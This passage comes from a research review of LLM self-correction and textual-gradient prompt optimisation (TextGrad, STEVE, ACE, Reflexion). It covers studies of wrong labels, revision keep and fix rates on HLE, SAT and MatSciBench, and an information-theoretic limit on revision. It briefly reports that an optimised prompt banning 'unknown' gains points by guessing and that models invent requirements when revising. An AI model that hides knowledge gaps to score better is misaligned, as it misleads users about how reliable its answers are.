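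Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 55.0%. The best published figure for GPT-4o at the time was 53.6%, on the "diamond" subset of 198 questions. If TextGrad was tested on the same subset, it got eight more questions right than the first answers did and three more than the best published result. TextGrad also had an advantage unrelated to criticism, because it could take a vote over several answers while the baseline was a single answer. A vote over the same number of independent answers might have improved accuracy as much.

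Even if criticism caused the whole gain, we could infer little from the result about missing facts. Like the Reflexion experiment on HotpotQA, the trial did not distinguish gains due to recalled facts from those due to better reasoning or luckier guesses.

The same loop can do more when the loss contains outside information. On hard LeetCode problems, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 23% to 36% when TextGrad used the results of running the code on a few tests, compared with 31% for Reflexion. In another trial, GPT-4o redesigned molecules after a simulator had estimated how strongly each would bind to a protein. The simulator supplied information that could hardly have been stored in GPT-4o's weights, since GPT-4o had just invented the molecules.

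### Criticism of errors that never happened

If written criticism works like a gradient, it should depend on the errors being criticized. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, using GPT-4 to criticize and edit prompts for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B. In one experiment, they altered Llama-2's answers to the training questions to create false errors, and gave GPT-4 these instead of the real ones. The resulting prompts did about as well as those based on real errors on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, object counting.

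The criticism hardly changed either. On object counting, a common complaint was that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one item. This complaint made up 12% of the criticisms of Llama-2's invented errors, 20% for Llama-2's real errors and 22.7% for GPT-3.5's real errors. GPT-4 sometimes repeated it even when the prompt already contained clear guidance on counting "a" and "an". From the second step on, more than half of the criticisms of a prompt repeated earlier ones. Ma and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was making "educated guesses" from what it already knew about such tasks.

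Some of those guesses were useful, though often worded in a way that did not suit the model. When Ma and colleagues took prompts that had been through one or two rounds of criticism and searched for better wordings, the results were usually better than those from a search that began with the original prompts.

A good instruction also has to affect the model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues tested this by inserting simple instructions, such as to include the word "Alright" in the answer. In most steps, Llama-2 followed them less than half the time and GPT-3.5 less than 30%. Even a correct fact in the prompt might therefore have had no effect on these two models, though newer models follow instructions far more reliably.

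### Training on wrong labels

Melcer and colleagues carried out a broader test, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the solver, critic and editor. They used three datasets:

- GPQA Diamond, with its 198 science questions.
- Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. The answer for each of three people is yes, no or unknown.
- Multistep Arithmetic, which defines new mathematical operators and asks the model to calculate with them.

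Each trial used 30 training questions, in ten steps of three. Melcer and colleagues ran 30 trials of each unvalidated setting, in which every new prompt automatically replaced the old one. They ran only five trials of each validated setting, which needed much more computation because each step produced three candidate prompts and tested them on 50 further questions.

In some trials, the critic received deliberately wrong labels. For GPQA, the label was the option after the correct one; for Web of Lies, it was a random answer; and for arithmetic, it was the correct number plus a random amount between −10 and 10. Each question kept the same label throughout. If the criticism worked like a gradient, training on these labels should have ruined the prompt.

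Using wrong training labels instead of correct ones caused no significant loss of accuracy. Melcer and colleagues made twelve comparisons between the two, covering three datasets, validated and unvalidated selection, and two ways of producing the edit. The smallest p-value was about 0.20, well above their threshold of 0.0125. Removing the labels caused a significant loss on only one dataset, Web of Lies, and only in the unvalidated trials.

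Their explanation is that the method mostly teaches answer format and general instructions, such as to reason step by step, to avoid concluding "unknown" or to be brief enough not to hit the length limit. It rarely draws on the content of any one question. This would also explain how giving no label could work worse than giving a wrong one. A random yes or no doesn't indicate the correct answer to the puzzle, but it still shows that the answer should be definite.

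Other comparisons fit this account. Asking Claude to improve the prompt without showing it any examples raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic, while merely rewording the prompt did not. However, training examples raised accuracy further on Multistep Arithmetic and, without validation, on Web of Lies. The chain of separate criticisms was significantly better than one direct request for a new prompt only on Web of Lies, again without validation.

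The failure to find a loss does not rule one out, particularly in the validated trials. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. For an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large, each comparison had a power of 0.79 with 30 unvalidated trials but only 0.12 with five validated ones. The validated comparisons would therefore have missed a large loss almost nine times in ten. Across the four comparisons on a dataset, the chance of detecting at least one such loss was 0.96. The unvalidated trials could also have missed smaller losses, and the results come from one model.

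Wrong labels may do more harm in the selection step than in the criticism step. In an exploratory test on Multistep Arithmetic with wrong training labels, making the validation labels wrong too lowered accuracy further. The p-value was 0.024 against a threshold of 0.025, so this is suggestive at best. The result is plausible because a false validation label directly affects which prompt is selected, while a critic can still give good general advice in response to a false training label.

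Melcer and colleagues also trained for 100 steps, so the model went through the same 30 questions ten times. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one, although a neural network would normally begin to memorise such a small set. When the labels were wrong, the model did not learn to give the wrong answers.

One of the most successful prompts for Web of Lies was based on a mistake. In this variant, a language model judged the answers without access to the labels, and it wrongly concluded that a puzzle had a definite answer for all three people when the answer for one was undetermined. The written criticism generalised from this mistake, and the resulting prompt stated that such puzzles always have definite answers and that the model should never accept "unknown" prematurely. Accuracy rose because "unknown" is rarely correct in this dataset. The same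 instruction could be harmful on questions of fact. If the score gives no credit for abstention, a prompt that forbids "I don't know" may gain a few points from lucky guesses while making the model less honest about gaps in its knowledge.

### What labels can carry into a prompt

Labels can in principle supply a missing fact. If a training question asks for a little-known person's birthday and the label is 27 December, the editor can write that date into the prompt, and the model will answer the question correctly as long as the date stays there. But the date doesn't help with anyone else's birthday, so thirty labelled birthdays supply only thirty facts, all about the training examples. The 100-step trials suggest that the editor seldom copies even those facts into the prompt.

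Labels are more useful when many questions depend on the same piece of knowledge. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called ACE with and without access to the correct answers. In ACE, a model attempts tasks, draws lessons from the results and collects them as short entries in a "playbook" that goes into later prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 performed all of these steps. In the offline trials, it built the playbook from training examples before the test. In the online trials, it answered each test question and then updated the playbook.

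| Task | No playbook | ACE with labels | ACE without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER, offline | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% |
| FiNER, online | 70.7% | 76.7% | 67.3% |
| Formula, offline | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| Formula, online | 67.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| AppWorld, offline | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |

In FiNER, the model tags items in financial reports with one of 139 types. Choosing between similar types is partly a matter of convention, and a convention that explains one label will often explain others. ACE gained 7.6 points offline with labels but almost nothing without them. Online without labels, the model did worse with the playbook than with none. Zhang and colleagues warn that misleading signals can pollute a playbook when there is no reliable feedback.

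Labels mattered far less on Formula, a set of financial calculations. The large gain without them probably came from better calculation steps or a better answer format, since the model had no other source of financial facts. AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated applications such as email, where the agent writes code and finds out whether it runs. That result is also external feedback, so removing the labels lowered the score by only 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues accept that if no model can extract useful lessons in a specialised field, the playbook will not contain any.

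### Adding expert knowledge

People can also write down what they know and let the loop edit it. In EGO-Prompt, the method introduced in *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2025), experts begin by listing causes and effects in their field. For road accidents, the list includes the claims that the driver's blood alcohol level greatly increases the probability of a fatal crash and that work zones can make serious crashes more likely.

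For each case, a model selects the relevant entries from the experts' list and turns them into guidance, then uses the case and the guidance to make a prediction. Textual gradients, based on labelled cases, suggest changes to both the instructions and the list. The editor may add, delete or alter an entry, and a change is kept only if it raises the score on 100 validation cases. In a task on hospital admissions during the COVID-19 pandemic, the loop added a link from the condition of the healthcare system to admissions and removed one from demographics to government restrictions.

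With GPT-4o mini making the predictions, the average F1 across three tasks (hospital admissions, crash severity and choice of transport) was 0.328 for the original prompt, 0.345 for TextGrad, 0.382 for ProTeGi and 0.410 for EGO-Prompt. Part of EGO-Prompt's improvement comes from the experts' list, which raised the average to about 0.362 without any optimisation. However, when Zhao and colleagues kept the list fixed and optimised only the instructions, the average fell to about 0.334, which is hard to explain except as noise or overfitting. They tested on 100 cases per task, reported the best of three runs and acknowledged that results can be unstable.

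The experts' entries are general statements, and GPT-4o mini had almost certainly stored some of them already, such as the fact that drunk driving makes crashes deadlier. The list may have helped mainly by presenting relevant knowledge to the model when it was needed. Where an entry was new to the model, the experts supplied it, and the labels helped to correct it only because the same relationship appeared in many cases.

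### Edits that undo earlier gains

Further edits can make an improved prompt worse. In one run described in *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), repeated edits raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 88.9%, but after twelve steps the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. The editor had kept adding rules for hard cases, and these rules interfered with easy ones.

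Criticism of a correct answer can be even more damaging. In an extreme example, an edit based on a correct case lowered a prompt's accuracy from 74.1% to 38.5%, while an edit to the same prompt based on a failed case raised it to 88.9%. But when Xu and colleagues trained on correct cases alone, the final scores on three datasets stayed within two points of the starting scores. Ma's invented errors and Melcer's wrong labels also led to criticism of correct answers, and did little harm.

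STEVE tries to prevent both problems. It draws criticism only from errors, and it tests each edit on four cases that the current prompt got wrong and on 20 that the original prompt got right. An edit passes only if

share of hard cases fixed > λ × drop in accuracy on the other cases.

The weight λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 per step. At the start, an edit that fixes one of the four hard cases and breaks two of the 20 others passes, because 0.25 is more than 1.5 × 0.10. If it breaks four, it fails. The rule weighs a prompt's fix rate against its keep rate, and measuring either rate requires labels.

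In Xu and colleagues' main trials, GPT-3.5 answered the questions and one of three stronger models criticised and edited the prompts. TextGrad lowered accuracy in five of the 30 combinations of task and stronger model, while STEVE lowered it in none. With GPT-4o as the stronger model, STEVE raised GSM8K accuracy from 76.3% to 86.2%. Without the check on previously correct cases, it raised accuracy to 84.1%.

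The trials included two subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On machine learning, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 60.1% with TextGrad and to 60.7% with STEVE, again with GPT-4o editing the prompt. A prompt has little room for facts that would answer unseen questions across a whole subject, so the gain of about 26 points more likely means that the first prompt had kept GPT-3.5 from using what it already knew.

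The method still helps recent models on some tasks. When GPT-5.4 edited prompts for GPT-5.4 mini, TextGrad raised the smaller model's accuracy on a hard object-counting test from 18% to 44%, and STEVE raised it to 52%. On a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, where the smaller model already scored 98.0%, STEVE added 0.3 points.

Rewriting can also destroy knowledge that a prompt has gained. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld. After 60 steps, its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes. In ACE, the model proposes separate entries and ordinary program code adds them to the existing ones, so the model never rewrites the whole playbook.

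## Re-tests with the correct answers withheld

Reflexion's results on HotpotQA, and many of the gains from textual gradients, depended on access to the correct answers. In 2023, Huang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, repeated earlier self-correction experiments without those answers and found that no improvement remained for the models of that year. Later researchers have found gains without the answers, but the most reliable gains are on problems that a model can check without knowing any further facts.

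### The 2023 comparison

Huang and colleagues chose three sets of questions on which others had reported large gains with oracle labels. The first was the GSM8K test set, which has 1,319 problems. The second was 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA, which are about everyday life and have five options each. The third was the same 100 HotpotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues had used, asked closed-book so that the model had to recall the facts.

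The prompts followed the pattern of the gift-bag example, and each model went through at most two rounds of revision. In the trials with labels, a program stopped the revisions as soon as an answer was right. In the trials without labels, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. GPT-3.5 was tested on every question, but GPT-4 was tested on only 200 from each of the two larger sets to save money.

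| | First answer | With labels | Without labels, one round | Without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 on GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 on CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 on HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

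Every score rose, but only when labels were used. Of the three benchmarks, HotpotQA comes closest to testing for missing facts. GPT-4 gained ten points on it when a program stopped revision at each right answer, and lost six over two rounds without that program. Each point is a single answer, because the test used only 100 questions. Huang and colleagues left HotpotQA out of their closer analysis because the sample was so small.

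When labels are used to question a model again only after a wrong answer, its multiple-choice score can rise even if it learns nothing from its review. After a wrong first answer, a program that guesses at random among the four remaining options, without repeating itself, will find the right one within two tries half the time. On CommonSenseQA, this would raise GPT-3.5's initial score of 75.8% to 87.9%, and GPT-3.5 actually reached 89.7%. It would raise GPT-4's initial 82.0% to 91.0%, but GPT-4 reached only 85.5%. GPT-4 probably did worse than random guessing because it tended to repeat its first answer, which was always wrong when it was asked again.

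### Whether the prompt caused the losses

The largest drop in the table is GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, where its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after revision. Even if every answer that was right after the revision had also been right before it, GPT-3.5 must have changed at least 49% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

The review prompt, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", implies that there are problems to find. Huang and colleagues accept that it may have biased the model toward choosing another option. They add that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look somewhat relevant to the question, so a model looking for a better answer will easily find a candidate. On GSM8K, which has no options to switch to, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it did change an answer, it was still more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one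 than the reverse.

To test the objection, they tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo (a later version of GPT-4) and Llama-2-70B. Each model answered 200 questions from each set. The scores after two rounds were as follows.

| Review prompt | GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | Llama-2, GSM8K | Llama-2, CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 91.5% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
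| Assume the answer could be right or wrong, and report serious problems | 90.0% | 83.0% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Decide whether the answer is right, and find the problems if it is wrong | 90.0% | 81.0% | 30.5% | 37.0% |
| Verify whether the answer is right, and explain | 91.0% | 83.5% | 41.5% | 43.0% |

The objection is partly right. With the last prompt, GPT-4-Turbo ended up one answer worse on each set of 200, which is not evidence of harm or benefit. None of the neutral prompts raised any score. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-2 lost at least 20 points with every prompt. After one round of the mildest prompt, its score on CommonSenseQA was 24.0%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

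Huang and colleagues did not try the neutral prompts on GPT-3.5, so it is unclear how much of the fall to 38.1% came from the wording. The figure is a poor illustration of failed self-correction, although it has become a standard one. It reflects both the model's inability to judge its answers and an instruction to find fault with them. GPT-4-Turbo's small losses under neutral prompts are better evidence of what the stronger models of 2023 could do.

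A newer model can also revise too many of its answers. Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 review its own clues in the word game Codenames, with a prompt that allowed it to keep a clue unchanged. It replaced 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. In Hangman it changed only 2.1% of its guesses, so how often a model revises its answers depends heavily on the task as well as on the model.

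### Equal effort and equal instructions

A real gain after revision may have a simpler explanation than self-correction, since the model has done more work and received more instructions by then. Huang and colleagues examined one earlier method for each of these problems.

The first was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds produce nine responses, so comparing the result with a single response is hardly fair. A simple way to use nine responses is to ask the same question nine times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The results on the whole GSM8K test set were:

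| Responses per question | Debate | Vote among independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single response scored 76.7%. Debate scored clearly higher, but voting did better than debate with the same number of responses, and a second round of debate did not help. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is better understood as a way to reach agreement among several answers than as correction.

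Voting works when a model's right answers match and its wrong ones vary. That is plausible for arithmetic, where mistakes can produce many different answers. It is much less plausible for a birthday the model never learned, because the right date would appear among its guesses no more often than any other.

The other test changed the instructions in the first prompt. In one of Self-Refine's tasks, a model had to write text that used 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to identify the missing ones. With those prompts, Huang and colleagues found that self-correction raised the share of words GPT-3.5 included from 53.0% to 61.1%, using seven calls to the model. When they rewrote the first prompt to ask for "*ALL*" of the words, a single call reached 81.8%, and running Self-Refine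 on top of it lowered the share to 75.1%.

This suggests a simple check on any reported gain for questions that depend on a missing fact. If the review prompt contains a definition, a hint or a list of common mistakes, the experimenter should put the same material into the first prompt.

### Reviews of the wider literature

Kamoi and colleagues applied similar standards to research published up to May 2024. After excluding unfair comparisons and unrealistic uses of the correct answers, they found no major study in which a model had corrected its answers on general tasks using its own feedback. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback. It also worked when researchers had trained models specifically to criticise or revise, though this usually took a lot of data, often more than 100,000 examples.

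They locate the difficulty in criticizing the answer. Models could generally repair an answer given reliable feedback, but could rarely produce such feedback themselves, except on tasks where checking is clearly easier than answering. One of their examples is a request to name politicians born in New York. A model may produce a list with several mistakes, and can then check each name separately. This helps if the model has stored a politician's birthplace but failed to use it while writing the list. If it never stored the birthplace, checking the name separately is no easier than answering the original request.

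Kamoi and colleagues also say that researchers who report that self-correction fails should use a strong review prompt and state whether they left out tools that would be available in practice. Most of the failures they reviewed involved simple prompts, so the models might have found more errors with better ones.

The results from CorrectBench, a set of tests that Tie and colleagues published in 2025, are more favourable. They mainly show that self-correction can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. But an ordinary instruction to reason step by step was competitive and used less computation, and models already trained to think at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, gained little from self-correction.

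### Logic puzzles, which contain everything needed for a check

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues reported clear gains from intrinsic self-correction on several kinds of task. The five models they tested were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a larger Gemini model (Gemini 3 Pro for some tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro for others).

The largest gains were on the logical formulas mentioned earlier, called Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. A typical problem in this experiment had 19 variables, each either true or false, and 40 conditions that all had to hold at once. One condition was that x14 or x19 must be true. A proposed solution that makes both false fails that condition, and checking this requires no knowledge of the world.

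| SAT (234 problems) | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% |

The models almost never made a correct solution wrong. DeepSeek kept 183 of its 184 correct solutions (a keep rate of 99.5%) and fixed 34 of the 50 wrong ones (a fix rate of 68%). At those rates, revision would help a model with almost any starting accuracy.

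Part of the gain might disappear under Huang and colleagues' fairness tests. The review prompt told the model to go through the conditions one by one, whereas the first prompt told it only to analyse the formula and satisfy all of them. Stav and colleagues made sure that the review prompt added no new information about the problem, but a better procedure can improve answers too. They also did not compare revision with a second independent attempt. Neither point is likely to explain the whole gain, because the models kept nearly all their correct solutions and could hardly have done so without being able to recognise them.

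Stav and colleagues then looked for the same relationship across the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated how easily someone could check an answer to each task without looking anything up. Tasks with higher ratings tended to show larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. It fell by 4.3 points on recommending films and by 2.5 on SportQA, a set of questions about sport. Each model answered only about 40 questions per task, so the losses amount to a handful of answers, and the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the result on any one task.

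### Expert questions, where the check needs the same facts

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is closer to the problem of missing knowledge. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, describes its 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. Many require long reasoning, particularly in mathematics, but others depend on a specialised fact, such as how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

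About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice. One asks for the standard Japanese pitch accent of the word for "younger brother" and offers four patterns and a combination of two of them. A model that hasn't learned the accent can review its answer repeatedly, but the question contains nothing to check the answer against.

Stav and colleagues gave their models 200 of the text-only multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, wrote a criticism of its answer and then answered again. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, which looks like a substantial gain on very hard material. In terms of individual questions, the results were:

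- 10 answers were right and stayed right.
- 17 went from right to wrong.
- 30 went from wrong to right.
- 143 were wrong both times.

The keep rate was therefore 10/27, or 37.0%, and the fix rate was 30/173, or 17.3%. On SAT the same model had kept 99.5% of its correct answers. Here it abandoned nearly two thirds of them, so it evidently had great difficulty distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because so few of its initial answers were correct.

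### Could random switching have produced the gain?

A model that changes its answers at random will sometimes pick the right option. The calculation below estimates how much this would contribute, using counts from Stav and colleagues, who did not make this estimate themselves.

Suppose that a model changes a share s of its answers, regardless of whether they are right, and that each change is a random pick from the other options. If each question has n options, then

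keep rate = 1 − s

fix rate = s/(n − 1).

DeepSeek changed 17 of its 27 correct answers, so s is about 0.63. The number of options per question is harder to establish. The exam's creators describe five or more, but *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson) found between 2 and 21 in the 513 text-only questions. A blog post, *Humanity's Last Exam baseline*, puts the average chance of guessing correctly at 16.25%, equivalent to about 6.15 options. The post is a weak source because its figures came from the AI model Claude and include questions with images, and its code assumes five options whenever it fails to count them. It is therefore safer to calculate the result for both 5 and 6.15 options.

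| DeepSeek V3.1 on 200 HLE questions | Wrong answers fixed | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random switching, about six options | 21 | 15.6% |
| Random switching, five options | 27 | 18.6% |
| Actual result | 30 | 20.0% |

DeepSeek gained 6.5 points of accuracy, and random switching would have produced 2.1 to 5.1 of them. The remaining gain is three to nine questions, with a standard error of about five questions due to luck in the picks and the small number of correct answers used to estimate s. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek did somewhat better than random.

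DeepSeek's final score is also consistent with guessing. After revising, it scored exactly 20%, the expected score for blind guessing on questions with five options. At the blog's rate of 16.25%, a guesser would get that score (40 out of 200) or better about one time in ten.

Random changes help here because DeepSeek's first accuracy was below the guessing rate, and random changes pull a score toward that rate. Its first accuracy was low because of how the organisers built the exam. They tried each question on leading models before accepting it, and a multiple-choice question went forward only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. This favours questions with a tempting wrong option. Sharma and colleagues found that 29 models, most of them newer than those in the screening, all missed the same 85 of the 513 questions. If the models had been guessing independently with a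 16.25% chance of being right, they would all have missed only about three of the same questions (somewhat more if many questions have long lists of options). On questions with a tempting wrong option, changing the first answer tends to help even a model that doesn't know the right one.

This also affects the significance test. Stav and colleagues mark DeepSeek's rise as statistically significant, using a test that compares the 30 repairs with the 17 losses. Those counts give a p-value of about 0.04 when testing only for improvement and about 0.08 when testing for change in either direction. Both versions assume that a useless revision would fix as many answers as it breaks, but when accuracy is below the guessing rate, a useless revision fixes more than it breaks.

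Stav and colleagues do not report how often DeepSeek replaced one wrong answer with another, which would help to settle the matter. If DeepSeek changed its wrong answers much more often than its right ones, it had some ability to detect errors. It could still have been unable to find the right option, because changing between 69% and 89% of the wrong answers and picking the replacements at random would have produced the actual fix rate.

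The same calculation gives different results for the other models.

| HLE multiple-choice | First accuracy | After revision | Keep rate | Fix rate | Fix rate from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 9.5% | 12.5% | 37% | 9.9% | 12–16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 23% | 12.4% | 15–19% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 37% | 17.3% | 12–16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 23.5% | 48% | 18.6% | 10–13% |
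| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 73% | 16.0% | 5–7% |

Mistral and Claude Haiku improved even though they fixed fewer answers than random switching would have, so their gains are not evidence of useful self-criticism. Both Gemini models fixed clearly more than random switching would have, so some of their revisions must have drawn on something better than chance, whether a recalled fact, better reasoning or the elimination of implausible options. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, still gained the least. It returned usable answers to 161 questions, fixing 17 and breaking 15.

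None of the five was compared with a vote over three independent answers, which would have used the same number of calls. The exam's creators also estimate that experts disagree with its answer key on 15.4% of the questions. When a model starts with only 27 correct answers out of 200, a few errors in the key can noticeably change its keep and fix rates.

### Materials science

The questions in *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) avoid the problem of lucky guesses because they are not multiple choice. The benchmark contains 1,340 problems from ten university textbooks on materials science. Almost all of the answers are numbers, and the rest are formulas. Five models, none of which wrote extended thinking before answering, attempted the 1,025 problems without images. The self-correction procedure was again to answer, look for problems in the answer and revise it. For comparison,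 the models also attempted the problems using Python code, which a program ran for them.

| | Step-by-step answer | With self-correction | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.3% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0% | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.5% | 67.3% | 68.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 68.8% | 66.9% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.4% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Self-correction lowered the scores of four models and left the fifth's almost unchanged. Because each column comes from a separate run, some of the differences may be noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the first and final answers within the self-correction runs. Across the five models, revision changed 342 right answers to wrong ones and 233 wrong answers to right ones, a net loss of 2.1 points.

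These counts and the final scores imply that about 67% of the first answers were right, with a keep rate of about 90% and a fix rate of about 14%. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only for a model that starts below about 58%, and all five probably started above that. Accuracy fell most on easy problems, by 2.6 points, and least on hard ones, by 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems having fewer right first answers to spoil and more errors to find.

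In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised a correct solution for a fault it did not have. Other causes included needless changes to rounding (8.7%), new calculation errors (6.9%), confusion about the subject matter (6.0%) and requirements the model had invented (5.4%). When both answers were wrong, the model repeated the first one in 56.1% of cases and gave a different wrong answer in 28.1%.

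Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a solution in materials science often takes nearly the same domain knowledge and care with numbers as producing it. One of their problems shows why. A spring needs a steel that can absorb at least 2.07 megapascals' worth of elastic energy per unit of volume, a quantity called the modulus of resilience. The steel's stiffness, or Young's modulus, is 207 gigapascals. The question is how strong the steel must be before it starts to deform permanently. With U for the resilience, E for the stiffness and σ for the strength, the relation is

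U = σ²/(2E), so σ = √(2UE) = 926 megapascals.

Suppose a model remembers the formula without the 2. It will calculate √(UE) and get 655 megapascals. Repeating the arithmetic, checking the units and rereading the question will not reveal the mistake. To find it, the model must either know the correct formula or derive it from more basic physics. Running the calculation in Python would not help either, because the program would use the same wrong formula.

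Unlike a SAT problem, which states the conditions for a correct solution, the steel problem does not state its most important condition, the formula.

Self-correction can still help on specialist questions. Of the 233 successful repairs, 28.6% involved a wrong formula and 24.2% a conceptual error, together more than calculation errors (25.1%) and misreadings (15.2%) combined. The models produced the right formula or concept on the second attempt without outside help, so they must have stored it, or enough to work it out, and failed to use it the first time. But they spoiled about three answers for every two they repaired, and a user without an answer key would have no way to keep only the repairs.

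### Why the wrong answers were wrong

Benchmark scores do not show whether a wrong answer came from a missing fact, failed recall or faulty reasoning. On HLE, a wrong guess about Japanese pitch accent counts the same as an algebra mistake.

This makes it risky to apply an average fix rate to questions of one kind. DeepSeek's 17.3% could come from fixing a third of its reasoning errors and hardly any of its knowledge gaps, or from fixing both at about the same rate by switching answers at random. The two possibilities have opposite implications for someone deciding whether to ask the model to think again about an obscure fact.

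Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort the errors in five models' MatSciBench solutions by type, counting only the first error in each solution. Gaps in domain knowledge, calculation errors and misunderstood problems were the most serious, and self-correction did not consistently reduce any type of error in any of the models. However, reading a solution doesn't always show whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge, because a missing 2 in a formula looks the same whether the model never learned the formula or misremembered it that time.

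To separate these causes, an experimenter has to either test what the model has stored before asking it to revise, for example with the sentence-completion and question tests that Calderon and colleagues used, or plant an error in a solution whose facts the model is known to have. Neither the 2023 re-tests nor the later ones on HLE and MatSciBench did either. They measure how often revision helps on errors with a mixture of causes, and the mixture differs in every benchmark.

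## Mathematical limits on what a second look can add

When missing facts are the only problem, there is a mathematical limit on what revision can achieve. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) proved this limit in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* for test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on a question after training has finished, for example by asking a model to review its answer. They wanted to explain why longer thinking had brought little improvement in their tests of 14 models, but the proof applies to any procedure that relies on a single fixed model.

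### From the true answer to the final answer

The proof concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Each question has a list of candidate answers, all equally likely to be right, and knowing the answer to one question doesn't help in answering any other.

The model's weights stay fixed while it works on the question. A procedure sends the model a prompt, collects the response, chooses the next prompt based on the exchange so far, and continues for any number of rounds. These prompts and responses form the transcript. The final answer may depend only on the question, the transcript and chance. This description covers a Self-Refine loop, a vote among independent answers and a long stretch of thinking. The procedure may also use the probabilities that the model assigns to each candidate answer, but not a search engine, a person or an answer key.

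Under these conditions, the true answer can influence the final one only through the weights:

true answer → weights → transcript → final answer.

Zhao and colleagues check the middle step round by round. Each prompt depends on the earlier exchange, and each response depends on the prompt and the weights. Neither depends on the true answer in any other way. For any given weights, then, a particular transcript is equally probable whether the person was born in March or in October, regardless of the number of rounds.

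The limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, which states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. If a scan has blurred a telephone number, copying the scan will not bring back the digits. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) puts it informally: "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it".

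### Information in bits

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. A birthday with 365 equally likely dates has log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits of uncertainty. Learning which half of the year it falls in removes about one bit, and learning the date removes all of them. If A is the true answer, B is some evidence and H stands for uncertainty, the mutual information is

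I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A given B).

The theorem is then

I(A; final answer) ≤ I(A; transcript) ≤ I(A; weights).

A second result, Fano's inequality, converts information into a minimum error rate. For a question with m equally likely candidates and I bits about the answer in the weights,

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m.

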